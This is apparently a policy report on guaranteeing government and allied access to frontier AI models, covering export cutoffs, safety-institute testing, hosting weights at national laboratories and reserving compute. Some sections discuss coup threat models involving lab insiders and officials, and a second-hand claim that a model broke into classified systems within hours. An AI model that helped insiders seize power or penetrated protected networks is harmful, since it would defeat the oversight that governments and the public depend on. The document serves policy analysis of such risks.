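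An outage of nearly three weeks would have been a nuisance for an allied agency that already had a list of flaws to repair. It would have been much worse for an agency that relied on Mythos 5 to monitor its network, because it would have had to switch to an older model overnight.

A contract with the lab would not have helped, because the lab has to obey its own government. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. That promise is valuable, but customers might be without the service until a court ruled.

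Commerce's legal case was questionable. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not have had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, and few lawsuits of this kind finish that quickly.

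A guarantee for allies therefore needs a promise from the American government as well as from the lab. Commerce could exempt named allied agencies in advance from any future restriction, much as it exempted selected partners on 26 June. This would protect allies from an order aimed at someone else, but an administration that wanted to cut them off could cancel the exemption.

### What Britain receives

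Britain's access is the best documented of any foreign government's, but it has been for testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 staff and £360 million in public money. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in April, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

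AISI also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By then Anthropic had switched off both new models for all its customers.

AISI's early access became less dependable when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it was released. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

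Later that month, the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early test of Astra is consistent with that account if American testers had gone first.

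On 11 October, Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed a Telegraph story that the administration had since dropped the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* he warned that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

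AISI gets models under voluntary agreements and uses them to measure risks. It works with British security agencies to prepare for threats, but there is no public evidence that those agencies can use an internal-only model for their own work.

The closest known British example of operational use is a series of hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. Participants used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, which staff then patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government has not said which models they used. If the models were on general sale, Britain got a good deal of defensive value without special access. Narayan has since announced that he and two other ministers will lead an urgent effort to use frontier AI on the government's systems.

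### What other governments sought

On 1 July, Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the European Union had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security specialists, and hoped to get Mythos also by "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Project Glasswing. The EU also sent a delegation to the United States to plan a wider dialogue on technology, which was expected to cover frontier models. Regnier said that European legislation was not up for negotiation.

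EU law already lets the Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI prefers this to the American executive order because the EU publishes its rules, while the American threshold is classified. But the AI Office's power is for evaluation, and labs are reluctant to open up to the office because it regulates them. If the EU wanted operational access, it would probably do better to request it for a cybersecurity agency that can't fine the lab.

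Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in setting the rules so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the argument over which NATO allies could use models like Mythos was still confined to the corridors of the July meeting in Ankara.

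Japan, Canada and Australia have institutes similar to AISI, but none received Mythos for safety testing in April. It is unclear whether their governments asked for it, then or later.

Meanwhile, the American government wanted allies' help with other parts of the AI industry. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the AI supply chain, including critical minerals. Asked whether this was consistent with restricting models, the State Department said that promoting American technology and protecting it "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Allies might reasonably have asked for early access to models in exchange for joining.

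Some governments are instead paying for alternatives. Britain is investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, including £1.1 billion for hardware, and an industry group that includes the arms maker BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. If the largest training runs cost over a billion dollars each by 2027, Britain's investment would pay for two at most. It could still produce a useful fallback, but it is unlikely to bring Britain level with an American lab.

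### Foreign officials as a check on Washington

The best argument for including allies is that an American president can't dismiss their officials. If a president and a lab's chief executive were plotting together, the heads of the NSA and CISA would work for the president, whose party might also control Congress. A British or Japanese agency with access to the same model could see for itself what the model could do, warn the public, and secure the military networks its country shares with the United States.

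Allies would also have a strong motive to act. Forethought argues that whoever seized power in the country leading in AI might go on to control the rest of the world. It therefore lists trusted foreign governments and international organisations among those who should get powerful AI capabilities, and says allied nations should ideally help oversee any single national AI project.

But an ally could not arrest the plotters. It would have to rely on publicity, sanctions or its place in the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Withholding them would slow the construction of future data centres, but it would not stop a coup that used existing ones.

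The plotters could also cut allies off first, as easily as Commerce did in June. Allies would keep whatever they had already learned and repaired, and the sudden loss of access might serve as a warning. But the warning would be ambiguous, because the June cut-off came from a dispute about safeguards, not a coup. To be a dependable check, an ally would need a copy of the model that Washington couldn't switch off, or a comparable model from a lab elsewhere.

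Dependence may also make allies timid, since a government that fears losing the next model has an obvious reason to keep its suspicions to itself. Leaders' silence about the directive at the G7 is weak evidence of this, because they may have had other reasons for avoiding the subject. Giving several allies access would be better than giving it to one, because the plotters would then have to silence all of them.

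### The security case against sharing

Commerce justified the June order by citing the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking ability gave this fear a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for restricting every foreign person worldwide on that basis. Allied agencies pose this risk too, since a spy in any of them could use the model or pass on its results.

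The software flaws an agency finds with a model may be easier to steal than the model itself. Even an agency that uses the model only through the lab's servers holds a list of the unrepaired flaws it found. If six governments search the same popular software, six agencies may hold much the same list. Like the NSA, some of them will be tempted to keep flaws for spying, including on each other. The allies would need a rule that members promptly report the flaws they find in shared software to its maker.

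Excluding allies also creates security risks. American forces and companies use allied networks, and attackers already have capable models. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Withholding the newest model from an allied cyber agency doesn't stop such a group, and it may leave the agency with more vulnerabilities for the group to find.

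RUSI adds that exclusion could push countries towards Chinese models that anyone can download. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a shift would mostly reduce American influence, and guaranteeing access for a few close allies would do little to prevent it.

As a possible compromise, the United States could use a new model for two weeks to repair its most sensitive systems before giving allies access. With a four-month doubling time, a two-week lag would leave allies only slightly behind in general capability. But the NSA could use those two weeks to look for flaws in allied networks, and the allies would know that.

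The case for sharing a model with allies is strongest for cyber defence within a small group whose members would use the model on their own systems and keep records that the others could inspect. The case is weaker for political strategy, because a foreign government could use the model to meddle in American elections, and Congress would probably never agree to share it for that purpose.

### The Quebec Agreement of 1943

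Forethought suggests that countries could share decisions about AI through agreements like the one Roosevelt and Churchill signed in Quebec in August 1943, during the Manhattan Project. They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information about it to third parties. A joint committee of Americans, Britons and a Canadian oversaw the cooperation.

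The Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over the atomic bomb's use but no bombs, so it is a model for sharing control more than for sharing access. Britain consented to the bomb's use in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. Such a veto suits a weapon that a government uses rarely and visibly. Agencies may run hacking operations every day and in secret, so allies could not approve each one. They might instead agree on forbidden targets, such as one another's elections and military networks, and check the records afterwards.

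A multilateral body that would use frontier models on its members' behalf would be a much bigger step, and no government is known to have formally proposed one. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, but his plan concerns how companies develop AI. Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

The wartime partnership also shows how fragile an ally's position can be. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress knew nothing of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most of the exchange. Britain gave up its veto in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

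## Hosting the models at national laboratories

An agency that uses a model on an AI company's servers loses access if the company, or a government with power over the company, cuts the connection. The agency can avoid this by hosting the model on machines that its own government controls. The US Department of Energy is an obvious candidate for host because it owns 17 national laboratories with some of the world's fastest supercomputers. One of these laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico, installed an OpenAI model in 2025.

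The simplest arrangement is for the AI lab to hand over the weights as an ordinary file, which the host's staff can train further on their own data. The AI lab can instead supply an encrypted copy, which the host's chips decrypt only inside a protected part of their memory, after a check that nobody has tampered with the machine. Officials can then query the model but can't read its weights. The encrypted copy is harder to steal, though a thief with enough time alone with the hardware might still succeed.

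Sealing a model would prevent the three laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, from training it further on their own data unless the AI lab that made it allowed this. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models "often fall short" on the laboratories' questions because the relevant data is secret. The three have therefore built a prototype model. Each laboratory trains it on its own data, and they exchange and average only the weights.

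### From the lab to a classified network

Transferring a model is easy. Labs rarely publish the size of their best models, but one with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. In May 2025, OpenAI staff brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

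Technicians then install the weights, and the software that runs them, on a network with no internet connection. They may have to rewrite some of that software, because a lab tunes it for particular chips. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design, while the Los Alamos machine uses Nvidia's.

Before anyone can use the system for government work, a designated official has to assess its security risks and sign an authorisation. The assessment covers the machine, the software, who can log in, and how information leaves the network. It often takes months, and a substantial change to the system can require a new assessment.

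This makes updates the hardest part of hosting. If the host approves one model at a time, each approval takes three months, and the lab always has a newer model by the time an approval ends, then the hosted model is three months old when it enters use and six months old when its successor replaces it. With a four-month doubling time, the lab's own model can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as the hosted model can. If the host could approve an update in a week and installed one every month, the lab's model could handle tasks at most about 1.2 times as long.

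Officials could approve the machine, network and software once and treat each later model from the same AI lab as a new data file. But some models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, are themselves a risk, so a few days of testing for each update seems a reasonable compromise.

The host removes the model when the contract ends or when it wants the chips for a newer model. Staff erase the weights and usually destroy any drive that has been connected to the classified network, since they can't send it back to a company. If they have trained the model on secret data, the altered weights are secret too. The AI company has to trust that nobody kept a copy, unless its own employees have security clearances and can watch the removal.

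### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories. It said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that researchers from all three weapons laboratories would share. Venado dates from 2024 and has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI, and 920 chips with only ordinary processors.

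| Date | Event | Months since OpenAI announced o3 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | 0 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 to the public | 4 |
| May 2025 | The weights arrive at Los Alamos | 5 |
| 28 August 2025 | Los Alamos announces that o3 is running on a classified network | 8 |
| April 2026 | Vox describes the installation and mentions no newer model | 15 |

The weights arrived about a month after the public release, which is quick for a government installation. Vox reports that scientists first used the model for general research and that Venado moved to the classified network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) had described the move as under way in May.

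When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the classified installation, it called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month. Guaranteed access from the start of internal use would have removed at least the four months of delay before o3's public release. The four months between public release and the classified announcement would have remained. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, that remaining delay alone would leave Los Alamos with a model that handles tasks half as long as OpenAI's current model can.

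It is not publicly known whether Los Alamos has since replaced o3. If it was still using o3 in April 2026, it was at least 15 months behind OpenAI's staff, who may by then have had a model that could handle tasks about 13 times as long as o3 could.

The laboratory planned to use the model to study how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, among other things. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly staff came to depend on it. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped AI could help find safer explosives and cheaper ways to make weapon components.

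There is much less public evidence of results. Los Alamos credits Venado with breakthroughs in materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid, but it dates them to the machine's first year, which ended before o3 arrived. Venado also runs physics simulations of nuclear weapons, which are a different kind of program from a language model. The laboratory may well have had good results from o3 in classified work that it cannot publish. The public record does show that a government host can install a frontier lab's model on a classified machine and that scientists will use it.

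### The case for Energy's laboratories

Few civilian agencies other than the Department of Energy could host a frontier model. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that the department suits a large AI research programme because "it has labs, it has computers." The department also has people who could use a model. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, counts about 40,000 scientists, engineers and other specialists contributing to its AI programme, though some come from private companies.

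Many employees of the weapons laboratories already have clearances and handle nuclear secrets every day. The laboratories' security record is good but not perfect. Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union while he worked at Los Alamos, and in 2000 two hard drives with weapons data went missing there for weeks before staff found them behind a copying machine. Models delivered on drives could be misplaced in the same way.

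The Department of Energy is also civilian. One of Forethought's coup scenarios involves a group of military officers. Such a group would find it harder to misuse a model, or to deny it to others, if another department held it. But the Department of Energy is only partly separate from the military, because its weapons laboratories make warheads for the armed forces and work closely with them.

### Machines, approval and the chain of command

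The laboratories bought most of their supercomputers to simulate physics. Simulating a warhead takes double-precision arithmetic, which keeps rounding errors very small, but AI models work well with much less precision, and chipmakers increasingly design for AI. Steve Monk, who manages high-performance computing at Sandia, says in Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* that finding chips for the laboratory's mission has become "a bit stressful". Newer machines may therefore be better for hosting AI models but worse for simulating physics, and under a guarantee, the two kinds of work would compete for time on them.

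Government machines also arrive slowly. Los Alamos is to get two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which Vox reported would debut in the summer of 2026. In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons programme, expected one server that summer for testing and full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026).

Venado's move to a secure network cut off a number of unclassified research projects. CISA would also have trouble using a machine on such a network, because it mainly protects civilian systems. Its staff would need clearances and accounts at a weapons laboratory, and someone would have to review every software flaw they found before the details could leave the laboratory. An unclassified machine at one of the Department of Energy's science laboratories would suit CISA better, but the weights would be less well protected.

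Hosting a model at a national laboratory protects an agency from the AI lab that built it, but not from the White House. The Secretary of Energy answers to the President, and although a private contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos, it works for the Energy Department. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*. The Energy Department responded by reviewing all its contracts and uses of that technology, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. A copy of Claude on the department's own machines would have been just as exposed to that order. A congressional office that is supposed to check the executive should therefore not depend on Energy's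 machines.

Finally, the Department of Energy has the computers, but the White House's June order on early access gave it no guaranteed say in the terms. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 assigned the design of the voluntary framework to the Treasury, the NSA (on behalf of the Secretary of War) and CISA (on behalf of Homeland Security). They had to consult the Commerce Department's standards institute and several White House officials. Energy could take part only under a clause about coordinating with other agencies "as appropriate". The order doesn't stop the NSA from asking Los Alamos to host a model.

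Three days later, the White House gave the Department of Energy two more tasks in NSPM-11. By early September, the department was to help draw up a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, and by early October it was to help start exchanges of data and models across separate secure networks. Those exchanges could make it faster to move a model from one approved host to the next, since an agency could receive a model that another had already checked. No results of either task are publicly known.

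### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI, and put the Energy Department in charge. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*).

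The agreements are memorandums of understanding, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025), and commit the companies to little. OpenAI described its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and a path to possible later agreements. No company is known to have promised the department an internal-only model.

By the summer of 2026 the programme had recorded a demonstration of a "Model Access Gateway", through which a researcher chooses a model, generates a key and starts work without a separate purchase, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The Department of Energy had selected 297 projects by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

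In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in commitments from partners. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported the $2.4 billion figure in October, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the contributors. Computing credits normally pay for time on a supplier's machines, so this part of Genesis looks more like subsidised access than hosting. It is still useful preparation for hosting, because thousands of scientists will learn to work with AI agents, and the gateway could later connect them to a hosted model as easily as to a remote one.

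The department is also pursuing models that no supplier could withdraw. *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* (Hansen) reports that Reflection AI said in May it would provide an open-source AI platform for all 17 laboratories. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department is developing a science model, Genesis-Science-1, with the company Arcee and will publish the weights. These would make good fallbacks, but there is no evidence yet that either will match the models that frontier lab staff use.

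### Other places to run a model

A commercial classified cloud is a set of data centres that a company such as Amazon runs for government customers, with cleared staff and no connection to the public internet. NNSA has used one to test Anthropic's models. The tests began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, then about a month old. By November NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

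The access was for testing whether Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear information, not for operational use. The testing led to a filter that detects worrying questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that in a preliminary trial on invented prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real conversations, however, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East.

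Livermore chose Anthropic's own service for everyday work. After a pilot, Anthropic opened Claude for Enterprise to the laboratory's entire staff, FedScoop reported. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) put that staff at nearly 10,000 people. An AI lab can turn on such accounts in a day, and they would get a new model whenever the AI lab allowed it.

| Host | Speed | Secrecy from the lab | Theft risk |
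|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Slow, unless officials approve updates in advance | Best, if the lab's staff have no role in the work | Adds a copy of the weights, behind strong physical security |
| Commercial classified cloud | Probably faster, since the site already has approval | Good, though the cloud company may be an investor in the lab | Adds a copy, but one site can serve many agencies |
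| Lab's own servers | Same day is possible | Worst, since requests pass through the lab's machines | Adds no copy, but agency data and findings may sit with the company |

There is little evidence on speed. NNSA's tests and the Los Alamos installation each began about a month after the release of the model involved, so the cloud should be faster mostly for later updates. A cloud operator can install a model once for many customers and employs people who do little besides this work.

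Hosting a model at a national laboratory doesn't by itself keep the work secret from the AI lab either. OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories provides for "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and for advice from OpenAI researchers with clearances. These provisions are sensible for safety, but they would be a serious weakness if the agency were using the model to defend itself against people at OpenAI. A drafter who fears insiders at the AI lab should have government staff do the review.

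A classified network may not protect the models' weights from theft. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying the head of the NSA told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner's account is second-hand, and an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder version, in which Mythos identified weaknesses in sensitive systems during a test. Even the milder version is a reason to search the host's network for weaknesses with the best model already available, and fix them, before the next set of weights arrives. A government host that held every frontier lab's best model would also be a more valuable target than any one of the labs.

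No single host suits every use, so a guarantee could reasonably combine several. Agencies would start on the AI lab's servers on the first day, with software that is public or not very sensitive. The NSA and the military would use the model on classified systems through a commercial cloud as soon as it was installed there. A national laboratory would use another copy for nuclear work and keep it as a reserve, in line with the White House's policy that no company should be able to switch off a system the military depends on. Someone who mainly fears foreign theft might leave out the reserve because it is one more copy to guard, but someone who mainly fears the AI lab's executives would consider it the most important copy, since it would keep running if they cut off the others.

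## Reserving enough computing power

A model can do only as much work as the chips running it allow, so an agency with the same model as a lab but much less computing power could do far less with it. Suppose, using an invented number, that searching the agency's software for flaws takes 200,000 hours of work by a single copy of the model. A lab running 10,000 copies at once would finish in 20 hours. An agency that got the model on the same day, but whose account allowed only 100 copies, would need 83 days.

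The computing power needed depends on how long each copy must run as well as how many copies there are. Copies can easily divide up a search of separate programs, but in other tasks each step depends on the last, so one copy has to work for hours. AISI compared spending a fixed budget on long runs, which leave room for extended work, with spending it on many parallel runs, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds. It concluded that a model's capability is "not a single score but a curve" that depends on inference compute.

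Computing power can also be concentrated among a few people inside a lab. Forethought warns that senior figures in AI projects "may be able to direct more compute to their own projects". If a few executives did this while government officials had a fixed amount of compute, sharing the model would do little to close the gap between the two groups.

### What more running time buys

Some of the best evidence comes from mathematics. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures. Bloom chose conjectures hard enough that a person who settled one could publish the result in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two,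 for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none.

OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when the researchers ran this test, so they charged it at an older model's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. The attempts that ran out of money had actually cost $545 to $572 each. The extra money let Astra settle one more problem, a question Erdős first asked in 1931, for $405. The researchers left that solution out of its score. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solutions from two to three, although Astra might have spent the money differently if it had been given the true budget.

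The researchers then let Astra try again, often with more money and a different setup. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it solved five of the 68 across all attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. The extra spending produced more solutions, but the cost per solution rose from about $10,000 to about $44,000. The later attempts were not systematic, so they give only a rough idea of how fast returns diminish.

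Extra spending helped partly by giving the model more chances to succeed. Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts. If each independent attempt had a one in three chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one solution 70% of the time, and ten attempts would do so 98% of the time. At those odds, a user who can afford to run ten copies would almost always get a result that a user running one copy would usually miss.

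Repeated attempts help much less when the chance of success is close to zero. Astra made 172 attempts across 56 of the other problems and solved none. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, there would be only about a 3% chance of all 172 failing, so the true chance of success was probably lower.

A better model may help more with such problems than any amount of extra running time. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the proofs that OpenAI produced with its internal model and published that month. It is unclear how much computing power those solutions took. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) criticizes AI companies for disclosing little about how they got their most impressive mathematical results, so outsiders can't easily separate the effect of a better model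 from that of a larger budget.

Mathematics also differs from most government work because a user can run a hundred attempts at a Lean proof and keep the one that works. The same is largely true of hacking, but an agency that asked for a hundred military plans would still need someone to decide which was best. The dollar figures may overstate the cost of finding an idea, since Astra also had to write each proof in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, the ordinary proof filled 18 pages and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

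### The cost of matching 30,000 agents

Suppose an agency wanted to match, all year round, the 30,000 or so agents that Anthropic had at work on its main internal platform in August 2026, and paid by the token, a token being a word or part of a word. Assume that each agent writes 100,000 tokens an hour and that the lab charges $20 per million. An agent then costs $2 an hour, and the annual bill is

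30,000 agents × 8,760 hours × $2 = $525.6 million.

All the inputs except the number of agents are assumptions, and the answer changes a lot with each of them:

| Agents | Tokens per agent-hour | Price per million tokens | Hours per year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 100,000 | $20 | 8,760 | $526 million |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | $20 | 8,760 | $105 million |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | $20 | 8,760 | $1.58 billion |
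| 30,000 | 100,000 | $5 | 8,760 | $131 million |
| 30,000 | 100,000 | $50 | 8,760 | $1.31 billion |
| 30,000 | 100,000 | $20 | 2,080 (office hours) | $125 million |
| 3,000 | 100,000 | $20 | 8,760 | $53 million |

The number of tokens each agent uses per hour is the least certain assumption. Mint reported a billion agent decisions for August. If they all came from the main platform, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour, and 100,000 tokens an hour would mean about 2,200 per decision. That is plausible for an agent that reasons at length before it acts, but too high for one that mostly opens files. Anthropic's agents also spend around 80% of a session waiting for a person. If its count includes waiting agents, 20,000 tokens an hour may be closer.

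The table also leaves out the cost of what the agents read. A model rereads much of its task each time it acts. Suppose it read 50,000 tokens at each of its 45 decisions and the lab charged 50 cents per million tokens read (I invented the 50,000 and the 50 cents). The first row would then rise from $526 million to about $820 million. Anthropic also has other internal platforms, so even this larger sum might not match the company's whole effort.

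CAISI could not pay such a bill, since $526 million is more than 50 times its annual budget. It is also more than the $455 million that the President had requested for an Energy Department AI initiative by 2024. The Genesis Mission is larger. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* cites a White House fact sheet that lists a $5 billion federal commitment to the programme's scientific challenges, on top of the companies' pledges. The bill for 30,000 agents would be about a tenth of the federal commitment, but the federal money is for work on energy, health, space and other fields.

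The company pledges would cover less than their total suggests. Nvidia promised $1 billion of the $2.4 billion and AMD $500 million, and both mainly make chips. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Anthropic's pledge would pay for 30,000 agents for about 15 weeks if a single agency got all of it, but more than 15 agencies are taking part. According to The Vanguard USA, the fact sheet doesn't give the delivery period for the credits or explain how the companies valued them.

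Secure computers may be harder to find than funding. If 30,000 agents each write 100,000 tokens an hour, together they produce about 833,000 tokens a second. To support them, the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos would need to generate about 325 tokens a second on each of its 2,560 AI chips continuously, leaving no time for simulating nuclear weapons. Whether it could do this depends on the size of the model. If a very large model managed only 100 tokens a second per chip, Venado could support about 9,200 agents.

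### How much a defender needs

An agency that only wants to defend its networks probably needs far less computing power than a lab, because it has no reason to copy most of the research and engineering that Anthropic's agents do. At $2 an hour, the 200,000-hour search described above would cost $400,000, less than a thousandth of the cost of matching Anthropic.

The defender would need many searches, though, because it has to find nearly all the serious flaws. Suppose the agency's software has 50 serious flaws, and each complete search has a 20% chance of finding any particular one. After ten searches, about five flaws would remain, and an attacker who searched once with the same model would find about one of them on average. After 30 searches, the chance that any flaw remained would be about 6%. The defender would have run 30 times as many searches as the attacker and spent $12 million,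 still only about 2% of $526 million.

These numbers are invented, and real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. The model would miss some however many times the agency ran it, just as Astra failed to solve most of the Erdős problems. An attacker with the same model wouldn't find those flaws either, but a better model might, so the agency would have to search again whenever the lab had one.

The agency would therefore need its computing power in bursts. Thirty searches take six million agent-hours, or about 3,000 agents running continuously for 12 weeks. Finishing in one week would take about 36,000 agents, more than Anthropic had running on its main platform. An agency that needs only a fiftieth of the lab's computing power over a year could thus need more than the lab's whole platform in the week after a new model arrives.

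A small staff can check and repair only so many flaws a day, which weakens the case for such a high peak. But the agency could still use a burst to search its most important systems first. A guarantee should therefore specify both a yearly amount of computing power and a peak matched to the number of findings staff can handle.

### Ways to reserve capacity

Computing power is scarce, so waiting to buy it until it is needed would be risky. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers were still asking for more.

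The lab could reserve a share of its computing power for government users and use those chips itself until an agency asked for them. A percentage is better than a fixed number of agents because it grows with the lab. A promise of 1,500 agents would have been 5% of Anthropic's main platform in August 2026, but would be only 2.5% once the platform doubled. The share should be a percentage of all the lab's computing power, including what it uses for training. Otherwise, the lab could shrink the government's portion by relabelling inference as training.

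Labs can measure such shares. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. A reserved share would need similar rules, for example on whether a security test of the lab's own model counts towards the government's portion.

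Under a related proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, policymakers would give labs incentives to move resources away from automated AI research if it passed a threshold for severe risk. Those resources would go to safety research, or to inference and new uses of AI. More inference capacity would make it easier for everyone to buy computing power, but the proposal would not reserve any for governments.

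Each recipient should have its own allocation of computing power. A congressional office that monitored agencies' use of a model would need enough to read the agencies' records. If those records matched Anthropic's billion decisions a month, at 2,200 tokens each, reading them would cost about $4.4 million a month, assuming a price of $2 per million tokens. This is affordable, but if an executive agency controlled the whole government share, it could claim an urgent need for the machines and leave the monitors with none.

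**Priority in an emergency.** An agency could pay for a modest everyday allocation plus the right to displace other users when it needs more. This suits a defender, whose needs come in bursts, and costs little in quiet months. The contract would have to specify how many copies of the model the lab must provide, how quickly, and for how long. For example, the lab might promise 10,000 copies within a day for up to two weeks. Without such terms, officials could declare an emergency whenever they were busy, or the lab could dispute a real emergency until it was over. A yearly rehearsal would test whether the agency's software can use 10,000 copies at once.

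A dangerous new model might lead several agencies and allied governments to invoke their priority on the same day, while hospitals and banks that rely on the lab's service also want more capacity. The contracts should set who gets capacity first. Neither a reserved share nor priority would be reliable in a plot by lab insiders, because the insiders would control the machines. A legal power to demand capacity might not help in time either.

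**Prepaid cloud contracts.** An agency could reserve chips from a cloud company and run a lab's model there, if the lab let the weights leave its servers. Frontier labs did not use most of the world's AI computing power as of May 2026, according to a newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so there is a lot of capacity elsewhere. But Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which relays a Politico report, says large suppliers often prefer long contracts with the biggest labs. An agency with one year's budget would be less attractive to them.

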